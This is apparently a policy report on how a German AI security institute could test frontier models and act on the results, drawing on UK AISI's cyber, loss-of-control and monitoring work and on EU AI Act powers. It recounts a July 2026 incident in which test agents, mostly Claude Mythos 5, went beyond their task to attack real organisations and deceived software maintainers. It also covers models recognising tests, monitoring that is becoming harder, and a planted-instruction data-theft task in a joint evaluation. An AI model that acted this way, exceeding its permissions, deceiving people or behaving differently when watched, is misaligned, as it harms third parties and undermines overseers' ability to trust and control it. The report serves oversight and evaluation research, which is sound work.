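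UK AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete by themselves. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. This change raised the implied growth from nearly threefold to nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

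The most useful British result for a German team that has to start with open models, which it can download, may be UK AISI's July 2026 comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks. Two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap has stayed at four to seven months, open models roughly as capable as the April version of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. The gap varies from model to model. In a joint British and American test, another open model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American closed models.

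Cyber ranges without defenders have become so easy that they no longer separate the best models from one another. UK AISI therefore planned to add active monitoring and a simulated response to intrusions. A German laboratory that copied the ranges of early 2026 would build a test that the strongest models had already begun to pass.

### Biology, chemistry and loss of control

Testers can safely measure a model's cyber abilities by having it attack a practice network. Having a model help make a real pathogen would be irresponsible, so tests for biological and chemical misuse rely on substitutes, such as sets of questions, long written tasks marked by specialists, and comparisons of how well people do harmless laboratory work with and without the model. Scores on these substitutes are a less direct measure of danger than cyber scores, because giving a correct written answer is much easier than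 making a working weapon. The AI Security Institute regularly researches models' chemical and biological abilities as well as their cyber abilities.

Specialised biological models need their own tests. In October 2026 UK AISI examined the effect of leaving dangerous data out of the training of downloadable protein models. This safeguard was effective and did little damage to the models' other abilities, but it might not survive further training. In another study, UK AISI examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to such tools gives less protection.

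To assess the risk of loss of control, testers need to know what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. UK AISI has separate sets of tests for whether an agent can copy itself to other computers and whether it can break out of a sandbox. To study a model's tendencies, testers give it an ordinary task and an opportunity to misbehave. They have checked, for example, whether models would sabotage research on AI safety. In a simulation published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra attacked software suppliers without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models.

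Testers measuring a model's abilities do everything they can to help it succeed, because they want to know its limits. The same help would distort a test of its tendencies, since a model that misbehaves after heavy prompting may never do so in normal use. Serious misconduct may also be too rare to show up in a hundred runs.

### Models that recognise a test

Such tests are much less informative if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as a system's ability to recognise a test. The model sometimes writes that it suspects a test, but in other cases researchers can detect the suspicion only by examining the model's internals.

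In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test by UK AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure comes from research that UK AISI published on 2 December. It does not mean that the model was certain it was being evaluated, or that it behaved differently in those runs.

A figure from Anthropic, which cheema relays, comes closer to measuring the effect. The company used tools that read a model's internal states and had a judge score each transcript from one to ten. A score of six or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so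 readers cannot tell which way to adjust their confidence. The complaint is fair, since a model that suspects a test might behave better to pass it, or worse because it assumes that nobody real will be hurt.

Hiding a test from a capable agent is difficult. In April 2026 UK AISI described putting OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform and trying to disguise where the agent was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who a human operator was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

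Testers can also monitor an agent during the test, typically by having a second AI model review its actions and written reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Any German test for loss of control will therefore need more than one kind of evidence. Testers could run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. For downloadable models, they can also look inside the model for signs of awareness of being tested.

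Another answer is to make the test more realistic, but this has its own dangers. UK AISI gave its agents access to the live internet because a real attacker would have it.

### The July 2026 incident

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes the investigation's findings. Testers had been comparing an old cyber range with a new one in 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations a total of 19 times.

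In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project and deceived its maintainers. One of them recognised the danger and rejected the code. The investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but UK AISI admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in a combined 44 runs. The sample is too small for precise rates, and the testers had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, so neither model was in the form that ordinary customers use.

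The testers had deliberately opened the internet connection, mainly so that agents could download tools, so the agents did not break out of their sandbox. In some runs, the testers had also misconfigured the instructions, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. This explains only part of the behaviour, because agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. The testers had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

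UK AISI had already had a warning from another test, which it described publicly a week before the discovery. That task was also impossible to solve because of a configuration error, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, which set off a security alert. UK AISI later conceded that it had not revisited its judgement about internet access quickly enough as models improved.

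The incident also weakened the test as a measurement. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and material it had left behind. Evaluators normally assume that runs are independent when they calculate success rates, but ten runs that can help one another give less information than ten independent runs.

It was initially unclear whether the agents had known that their targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this by repeating the evaluation in a simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser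 extent.

The possibility that the model thought it was only being tested is therefore a weak excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model whose reasoning can lead it to treat its victims as imaginary could do the same outside a laboratory. Neither the incident nor the simulations can establish how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

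UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and resumed most of its testing around the end of September. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes it had made by then: tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring of evaluations, and a revised approach to designing tests and test environments. Under the commitments in the earlier incident report, staff would have to justify each internet connection, monitoring would be able to block an agent's actions, and someone would check beforehand that a task had a proper solution. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

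The problem also occurred outside Britain. In the same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). In November the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance on preventing such accidents. It advises testers to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, limit its permissions, use passwords that expire quickly, and practise shutting a test down. It also warns against relying only on instructions or a model's own safeguards. Telling the agents in July to leave outsiders alone might have helped, but would not have been enough.

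### What a German laboratory would need

Wählisch concludes from the incident that DE-AISI must tightly restrict what its agents can access and do, monitor them throughout a test, and have someone independent investigate anything serious that goes wrong. He adds that the institute should examine its own security as critically as it examines that of AI companies. This matters particularly in Germany, where half of the institute belongs to the agency that advises others on computer security.

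The German government has not published a technical plan, but the British tests give some idea of the computing a laboratory would need. Ten attempts by one model on one range, at up to 100 million tokens each, would use up to a billion tokens. At an assumed average price of €10 per million tokens, that would cost at most €10,000, much less than the salaries of the people who build the range.

Testing is expensive because a precise estimate requires many attempts. To measure a success rate of around 30 per cent to within ten percentage points either way, testers need about eighty attempts, which can use up to eight billion tokens. At the same assumed price, eight billion tokens cost €80,000. Adding a second range and a few comparison models could bring the cost of examining one new model to several hundred thousand euros. Axios reported in July that soaring computing costs and the pace of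 development were already putting pressure on evaluators. UK AISI has published a tool that reduces the cost by stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough.

A closed model runs on its developer's computers, so the institute mainly needs servers for the simulated network. The institute would have to run downloadable models on its own specialised chips, or on rented ones that it trusts, and would need further capacity to retrain them and see whether their safeguards survive. A shared university supercomputer might be adequate for published models, but it would be poorly suited to a model that a developer had lent in confidence.

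The German team could use Inspect, the testing framework that UK AISI has released publicly along with parts of the engineering behind it, rather than write all its own software. Tasks are harder to share because published solutions may end up in a later model's training data. Germany would therefore need some unpublished tasks, preferably based on systems common in German utilities and public offices. The BSI should know these systems better than any foreign partner.

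The facilities needed depend on the test. Cyber tests need a network that staff can disconnect from the internet and from both agencies' other systems. For unreleased models, the institute should also record what people do in the restricted room. It should store dangerous biological findings separately so that cyber testers cannot come across them by accident. As long as the staff remain at their two agencies, the institute will have to equip both sites or make some people travel.

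Staff are likely to be harder to find than rooms or computers. Even a laboratory that tested only for cyber risks and loss of control would need specialists who understand attacks, engineers to build ranges and scaffolds, someone to handle the statistics, and people with the patience to read long transcripts. As a rough estimate, twenty or thirty people might be enough to start with, compared with more than a hundred technical staff in Britain. Biological and chemical tests would need scientists as well.

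A separate group should watch the tests, because people who want an agent to finish its task may be slow to stop it. The British agents' unauthorised activity began on Saturday 25 July, and the security team noticed it on Tuesday morning. Keeping one person on watch around the clock takes about five full-time employees. If DE-AISI cannot spare them, it could run its riskiest tests only during office hours and have the system cut the connection as soon as an agent tries to reach anything outside the range.

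## What can follow from a finding

Suppose an American developer lends AISI Deutschland an unreleased model for two weeks. The testers have it attack a practice copy of a municipal utility's network, and in four of ten attempts it takes over the computers that control the pumps. To get in, it exploits a previously unknown flaw in remote-maintenance software that real utilities also use. The developer plans to release the model in three weeks.

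The testers now know that the model can carry out a serious attack and that a widely used program has a security flaw. German authorities have an established procedure for handling such flaws but hardly any for handling a model with this capability.

### Whom the institute can tell

The institute can describe the attack to the developer and recommend stronger safeguards or a later release. It can also brief the Digital and Interior Ministries, and through them the National Security Council. It cannot order the developer to do anything. Its report alone does not allow ministers to do so either, because the German state needs a statutory basis to give a private company orders.

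The institute would normally tell the developer first, since only the developer can change the model before its release. The developer could add filters, retrain the model or, as Anthropic did with Mythos, offer it only to approved partners. Many findings will probably end in a fix that outsiders never hear about. Difficulties arise if the developer disputes the finding or does not want to give a competitor a month's advantage.

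For that case, Wählisch wants the government to settle which authority can demand corrective action, when the BSI, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office must be involved, and when the public should be told about the danger. The government does not seem to have published an answer to any of these questions.

### The Commission's powers

The European Commission has the strongest powers over the developer. Article 88 of the AI Act gives it the exclusive right to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. Its powers are in Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101, which the Commission publishes online as amended up to July 2026.

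| Article | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand the developer's documentation and further information | It needs them to check compliance, or the Act's scientific panel has made a well-founded request |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | The information it has is insufficient to judge compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk at Union level; it must first consult the board of member states |
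| 93 | Require the developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it | The measure is necessary and appropriate; an order to reduce a risk also requires serious concern arising from an Article 92 evaluation |
| 101 | Fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer intentionally or negligently broke the rules, withheld information or access, or ignored a required measure |

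For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the percentage sets the limit. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives the example of Google's parent company Alphabet, for which the limit would exceed €9 billion. It also gives a lower limit of 1 per cent for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but Article 101 applies the full limit to every breach. The Commission must hear the company before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

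Developers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, four weeks before the German institute opened. Just before 2 August 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. This package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026), but it did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

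The package also gave the AI Office more to supervise. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a product built around a model. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has sole responsibility for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A developer's own chatbot is an example.

### Why an unreleased model is a hard case

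On paper, the Commission could therefore do everything that the German institute cannot. But the model in the example is unreleased, and Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the July amendments kept this exclusion.

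The law firm CMS wrote in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* that it was uncertain whether the EU had any authority over Mythos at that point, and that Anthropic could probably rely on the exclusion if it had to. CMS also found it unclear whether the Act would apply if a developer had blocked its model in the EU but somebody used it to break into computers there.

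A developer may already be using the model for its own work. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal use does not extend to models with systemic risk. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) explains that, on such a reading, the Act would cover a model used internally only if its developer had built it into a system.

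If the developer's engineers had been writing software with the model for months, the Commission would have an argument for acting before the launch. The argument would be weak if they all worked in California, because the Act defines putting a system into service as supplying it for use *in the Union*.

A limited release is easier to judge. The Act defines making a model available as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and does not require the developer to offer it to everybody. If the developer gave the model to a few German companies as part of its business, the Commission's powers would probably apply.

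The Commission may also know about the model before the institute does. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models. The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and to use its formal powers if these are not enough. It would therefore probably respond to a German warning by talking to the developer first. A developer that wants European customers in three weeks has good reason to take part, because the full powers apply from the day of the launch. The exclusion matters much more if the developer plans to keep the model for itself or release it only outside Europe.

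### How fast the Commission could act

Three weeks is very short for a formal procedure. Before it evaluates a model, the AI Office has to consult the member states, then request access from the developer and set a deadline for providing it. Christoph looks for a precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened its first proceedings within months of that law's duties taking effect for the largest platforms, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. An order to restrict a model could come sooner than a fine, but is unlikely to come within days.

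The AI Office is also small. It began enforcement with a team of 36, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The organisation Pour Demain recommends that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* (2026), citing Politico, reports that in April some of the Office's officials thought it lacked the staff and the standing within the EU to handle a major crisis.

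A careful German report could save the Commission's small team a lot of work, but it could not replace the Article 92 evaluation that the Commission must carry out before it can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this evaluation, and German testers might qualify. However, they would then be working for an enforcement authority, which the institute's founders wanted to avoid.

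Article 90 of the Act allows one outside group, the scientific panel, to send the AI Office a formal "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. The panel has 60 independent experts and held its first meeting only recently, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An alert must name a contact at the developer and give the facts and reasons behind it. The Commission may then use its powers, but does not have to.

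Article 90 does not give national institutes the right to issue alerts. AISI Deutschland can write to the AI Office, but its letter would have no special status. The institute would do better to write to the scientific panel as well, since the panel can issue an alert based on a good report.

### What the BSI can do

The flaw in the maintenance software is a much easier problem. Germany's revised law governing the BSI took effect on 6 December 2025, according to SZA's *Aktuelle Entwicklungen im Bereich Cybersicherheit* (2026). Under section 5 of the text printed by the Bundestag (2025), the BSI must report a vulnerability it learns of to the manufacturer without delay, unless it is already public. It should also inform third parties who need to protect themselves, and warn the public or the groups affected.

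In the example, the software company would start repairing the flaw while the utilities disconnected remote maintenance or watched it more closely. None of them would need to know which model had found the flaw, so the BSI could protect them without identifying the model's developer. The provision concerns vulnerabilities reported to the BSI, so the government should make clear that a flaw found in the institute's own tests counts as reported.

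The BSI can do much less about the model. A model's ability to attack other people's computers is not a defect in the way a hole in a program is. A safeguard that anyone can get round is closer to one, and the BSI could perhaps warn customers about it after the release. The BSI issues such warnings when a manufacturer has responded inadequately or not at all, according to its *Warnings concerning vulnerabilities in information technology products and services*. A warning can hurt sales, but the product stays on the market.

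In a statement to the Bundestag on the revised law, the BSI wrote that its authority over service providers was not enough for comprehensive protection against cybercriminals. It also said that it could not use its knowledge of attackers and their tools outside government networks, where it wanted to look for malware that attackers plant in advance and leave inactive until a crisis. A powerful model used by criminals or a hostile state could make both gaps more serious.

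Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, sets minimum security standards for products with digital elements, and a Bundestag bill would make the BSI responsible for enforcing it in Germany. The act will help against manufacturers who sell insecure software, but it is unlikely to help against a well-secured model that is good at breaking into other companies' products.

### What the Federal Network Agency and the Council can do

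The Federal Network Agency supervises AI systems on the market, so it could do nothing about the unreleased model. After the release, a German company might build the model into a product that controls water pumps. If that product counts as high-risk, Article 83 lets the agency require the provider to correct formal faults, such as missing technical documentation. If the provider does not, the agency can restrict or prohibit the product, or have it recalled or withdrawn.

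These powers will be of limited use for some time. The rules for most high-risk systems begin only in December 2027, and the agency has no authority over systems provided by the developer of the underlying model. It already enforces the Act's prohibitions and transparency rules in its field, but a product can meet the transparency rules and still help an attacker. The agency can also ask the Commission to act, and this power makes some developers nervous about giving it access to a model.

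Supervision is even less uniform in the sixteen federal states. In June, when the Bundestag was about to pass the German implementing law, Bitkom pointed out that the states' public bodies might use AI without central monitoring by the Federal Network Agency. It warned that without binding coordination, Germany could end up with sixteen interpretations of the same rules. A finding about a product used in state hospitals or police forces might therefore need a separate response in each state.

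The National Security Council can direct the rest of the federal response, though it has no power over the developer. It could decide that federal bodies will not use the model, have the ministries assign extra staff to protect utilities, or ask the Chancellor to raise the matter with the US government. It could also share the finding with allies or classify it. These decisions could take effect within days, faster than any formal step by the EU. A general ban on the model in Germany would need a statute.

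### National security and the Union's idea of risk

Article 2(3) of the AI Act leaves national security to the member states, whichever body they entrust with it. The Act also does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These provisions protect Germany's freedom to run an institute and keep its findings secret, but they give no German authority power over a developer.

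The Commission's strongest powers over a dangerous model depend on systemic risk. Under the definition reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, such a risk must come from a model's most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the Union market, and be able to spread at scale across the value chain, from the developer to the companies that build on its model. The impact can come from harm to public security, so the concept is not purely economic. But Pralle and colleagues stress that the concept does not refer to any single member state's exposure.

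The example shows how a finding can leave neither Germany nor the Commission with clear power to act. Suppose that the model is unusually good at attacking one control system, and that nearly all the utilities using it are in Germany. The German government would see a potential national emergency. But the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk only if the risk is systemic at Union level, which it might reasonably doubt. Germany would be responsible for its own security but have no power over the developer.

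The gap is smaller for most cyber findings. A model that can break into German networks can usually break into French and Polish ones too, because they run much of the same software. The Commission also names cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argued in June that existing law mostly covers the dangers that Mythos raised and that Europe does not need a new law. That seems right for a general-purpose model on the European market, but less convincing for an unreleased model or a specialised biological model outside that category.

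The government may also be reluctant to tell the European Commission everything it knows. To show that a risk is serious, it might have to reveal which German waterworks are vulnerable, and the danger grows as more people learn this. It could instead describe the kind of system and withhold the list of sites, but the Commission would then have to take part of the German case on trust.

### Research without a route to action

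Wählisch's main criticism is that an institute without a formal route from evaluation to action could produce impressive research that changes nothing. The example only partly supports this, because even without a new procedure, the software company would repair its flaw, the utilities would take precautions, and the developer might well improve its safeguards. But a finding matters most when the developer refuses to improve them, and in that case his criticism applies fully.

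The EU has the same problem at its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, when The Next Web noted that it was unclear what would happen if the tests revealed something serious. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency was testing.

The usual argument for keeping research and enforcement apart is that developers will not share their models with a body that might punish them. Separation also makes it easier for testers to report uncertain results. Four successes in ten attempts are a good reason to worry, but a company's lawyers would point out how uncertain the true rate is. If every such result could lead directly to a recall, testers would be under pressure to report only what they could defend in court, and warnings would come later. An enforcement authority also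 has to hear the company's side and weigh whether a measure is proportionate, which cyber specialists are not trained to do.

These arguments support a separate institute, but they do not support leaving open who receives its findings. A rule about who receives a report would not make the institute's staff regulators. The Commission would still have to conduct its own investigation, and the developer would keep all its rights.

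Pralle and colleagues would have the institute share only general findings with the two German agencies. The AI Office could not tell from such findings which developer to call. The government could therefore add a narrow procedure for grave findings. The developer would receive the finding at once and have a fixed period to respond, ending well before the planned release. The institute would then repeat the test. If the danger remained, the institute's head would have to inform both ministries and the AI Office, naming the model, and the Council would decide how to protect Germany in the meantime.

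The government would need to define "grave" in advance, for example as the ability to take over a defended network without expert help. Otherwise developers would fear that any bad result could reach the AI Office in Brussels, and ministers could still be arguing about the definition as the release date approached. Some developers might still refuse to lend a model on these terms. But a company that plans to sell its model in the EU will come under the AI Office anyway, so the procedure would mainly start their contact a few weeks earlier.

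### When to publish

The BSI's practice with software flaws is a reasonable starting point for publication. The BSI gives the manufacturer a chance to act and warns the public if the manufacturer does not. In the example, the institute would say nothing publicly while the developer was working on better safeguards. Publishing during those weeks would reveal a trade secret and let criminals know what was coming. The utilities could still get their warning confidentially.

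The institute has much less reason to stay silent once the model is on the market. Customers need to know how dangerous the model is, and the developer may already be advertising that a government tested it. The institute could publish the attack's success rate, the test conditions and whether the developer has fixed the problem, but should withhold the instructions and tools that made the attack work. It might have to withhold more about a biological finding, since even the name of a promising method could help somebody.

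The case for publishing a finding is harder to make when the model stays unreleased and nobody can use it. Publication can still be useful, because other developers tend to catch up. CEPS describes the delay of about six months before an openly available model matches a closed one as a window in which defenders can prepare. A German finding published after two or three months would still leave small utilities some of that time. If the institute waited a year, attackers might already have a free model with the same capabilities.

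Somebody also has to decide whether to publish a finding, and a minister may not want to announce shortly before an election that German waterworks are vulnerable. One remedy is to publish findings automatically after a fixed period unless the Council classifies them. The government could still keep a dangerous result secret, but it would have to make a recorded decision to do so.

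## Cooperation abroad and common standards

Risks from frontier models usually affect more than one country, so one government's findings are useful to many others. For now, Germany can gain more from exchanging findings than it can contribute, because its institute has published no tests, while several partners have been testing models for years.

### The international network

Governments with AI safety or security institutes founded an international network in November 2024. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed it from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's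 *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

The network dropped the word "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had done. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) had suggested that members seek agreement on safety frameworks, the rules AI companies set themselves for handling dangerous models. The members have since concentrated on how to measure what models can do. This aim is more modest, but governments can agree on how to run a test even when they disagree about which risks matter.

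Germany endorsed the Seoul statement that led to the network but has not joined. It was originally supposed to join, according to *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* (Fox and Leicht, 2025), an article by two members of the think tank Kira. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (UK AISI, 2026), published in July, does not list Germany among the members. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still counted ten member institutes in November.

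Germany had no institute until the end of August, which was the obvious obstacle to membership. Pralle and colleagues infer from the government's joint statements with Britain and France that it wants the new institute to join. However, having an institute does not automatically make a country a member. India has one, as Wählisch notes, but is not on the list of members.

### What the members do together

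The members have published three joint tests. The most recent report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026), covers a 2025 exercise on AI agents in which every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cybersecurity.

The participants assembled 158 tasks for Singapore's part of the testing, half on fraud and half on leaks. Most came from public collections, and the testers often had to turn a question for a chatbot ("how can I do this") into an instruction for an agent ("do this for me"). Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The institutes then translated the English tasks into eight other languages. If both agents attempted every task in all nine languages, there were 2,844 runs.

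Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a planted instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. Still others were careless, such as a request to post a list of tweets, one of which included a password. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure, so an agent could not score well by refusing everything.

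The agents worked only with simulated tools, which made the test less realistic but ruled out accidents like the one at UK AISI in July 2026. The testers wrote these tools by hand. They had considered having a language model simulate the tools, but the same action could then have had different results in different runs.

Two other AI models judged each run, and human annotators then checked the verdicts. Comparing the human and AI verdicts shows how far a laboratory can trust automatic marking in each language, which matters because nobody can read thousands of transcripts for every new model. The measure of agreement is rather coarse, though. If a human judged that an agent had partly carried out a fraud and the AI judged that it had done so fully, both verdicts counted as "fail" and therefore as agreement.

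The participants cared more about the method than about the scores, and the tested models are identified in the report only as A and B. The exercise mainly produced a set of working practices. For example, the tasks were fairly easy to translate, but the tools were computer code, and the institutes had to decide which parts of the code to translate. They agreed to follow the usual coding practice in each language as far as possible. They also used two AI judges, instead of one as in the previous exercise, to get a more reliable picture of how well such judges work.

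The exercise did not include German, so it gives the government no evidence on whether an agent's safeguards work as well in German as in English. Supplying translators and annotators would be an inexpensive first contribution for the German institute.

Such a contribution would not make the institute independent. Adan and colleagues found that the institutes that led each of the three exercises also ran the models. Kenya progressed from annotating results to designing tasks, but they found no record of it running a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed. A German institute with borrowed staff will probably start in a supporting role too. That is a good way to learn, as long as the institute also builds the means to run and repeat tests by itself.

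### The joint statements with Britain and France

Britain was looking for partners before Germany had an institute. After UK AISI tested Claude Mythos in April 2026, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

The two governments later published a statement, reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce as *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*. They promise to "share best practice on AI evaluation", including on what advanced AI means for cybersecurity, and to "align research priorities". UK AISI and its ministry are to work with the German institute and both ministries behind it. Digital Minister Wildberger added that the cooperation was "open by design" and took account of the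 powers that EU law gives the AI Office.

At their joint cabinet meeting on 17 July 2026, France and Germany announced "future collaboration" between the French institute, INESIA, and "its German counterpart" (Franco-German Ministerial Council, 2026). The two institutes are to share best practices and contribute to European efforts. A separate statement on AI the same day presented the partnership as a complement to EU and UN frameworks, according to MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026).

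Both documents contain the phrase "build capability through exchanges of knowledge and expertise", which suggests that German officials used much the same draft for both. Neither mentions unreleased models, joint tests or classified findings. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reported that the British agreement also covered international standards, but the published text contains no specific commitment on them. Australia's memorandum with Britain is somewhat more concrete. According to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), it provides for sharing information on emerging AI capabilities and risks, and on test methods.

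The vague wording is understandable, since the German institute had no head or laboratory when the governments agreed to the text. By early August, the Digital Ministry had reported that exchanges with Britain, France and the AI Office were under way, but it has not said what they cover.

### France's INESIA

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is the foreign institute most like the German one. It opened on 31 January 2025 and brings together four existing bodies without being a new legal entity: the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computing research institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government unit that gives regulators technical help with digital platforms.

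France and Germany both started with borrowed staff, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, is the natural counterpart of Germany's BSI. France partnered ANSSI with researchers and a measurement laboratory, LNE, while Germany partnered the BSI with a regulator, the Federal Network Agency. According to LNE (2025), the laboratory had worked on measuring AI for more than 15 years and had carried out over 1,500 evaluations of AI systems. These covered language processing, image processing and robotics, so they were mostly not tests of frontier models, but people who have done this work know how to design a fair test and state its margin of error. Germany has comparable bodies, such as the research centre DFKI and the national metrology institute PTB, but neither is part of the nucleus.

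INESIA's record suggests that an institute can be useful abroad without a legal form of its own. France is a member of the network, supplied tasks for the joint test of agents and ran its own variation of that test. INESIA has also published advice for evaluators with few resources, which would suit the German team. The advice is to establish first which decision a test is meant to inform and what result would change it, then to begin with light tests and investigate further only where these find something.

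On 18 June 2026 DFKI and Inria signed an agreement for a joint AI centre, which is already a more concrete Franco-German link than the ministers' statement. The centre will research secure and trustworthy AI in line with European standards (DFKI, 2026). The German institute could use this link to reach Inria, one of INESIA's four members, but DFKI would first need a defined role in the institute's work.

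### From a test to a standard

A new test usually begins as one team's work. It starts to become a standard when other teams can run it and get comparable results.

The teams first need a shared benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them. Germany could contribute tasks in German and practice networks modelled on those of its own utilities. To keep some tasks out of training data, institutes have to exchange them privately, which requires more trust than publishing them.

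They also need to agree on how to run the test and report the result. In February 2026 the network's members announced a first consensus on clear objectives, reproducibility and transparency, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). In July they completed a guide, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026). In it, they ask evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, mark every model's answers by the same criteria, and check a sample of the automatic marking against human judgement.

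The guide is less strict about the prompts testers give a model. If they want to know how well a particular prompt works, they should keep it the same for every model. If they want to know the most each model can do, they may adapt the prompt, because a prompt that suits one model could make another look weaker than it is. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the testers report whether they adapted the prompt.

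Canada's institute has proposed that evaluation reports be as open as possible about aims and methods, but leave out dangerous biological or cyber data and details of how to get round a model's safeguards. The German institute could adopt this rule before its first publication so that developers know what to expect.

The guide builds mainly on a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent agency of the American AI centre. In February, NIST (2026) noted that the network's early consensus reflected much of the centre's work, and that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there. The American method may well be the best available, but the United States also had the most influence because it had a draft ready. Germany was not a member of the network.

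The guide covers existing automated tests, mainly of what a model can do. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The German institute needs these for its first two subjects, cyberattacks and loss of control. The members plan to take up agents next, so a German team with good results could still influence that work.

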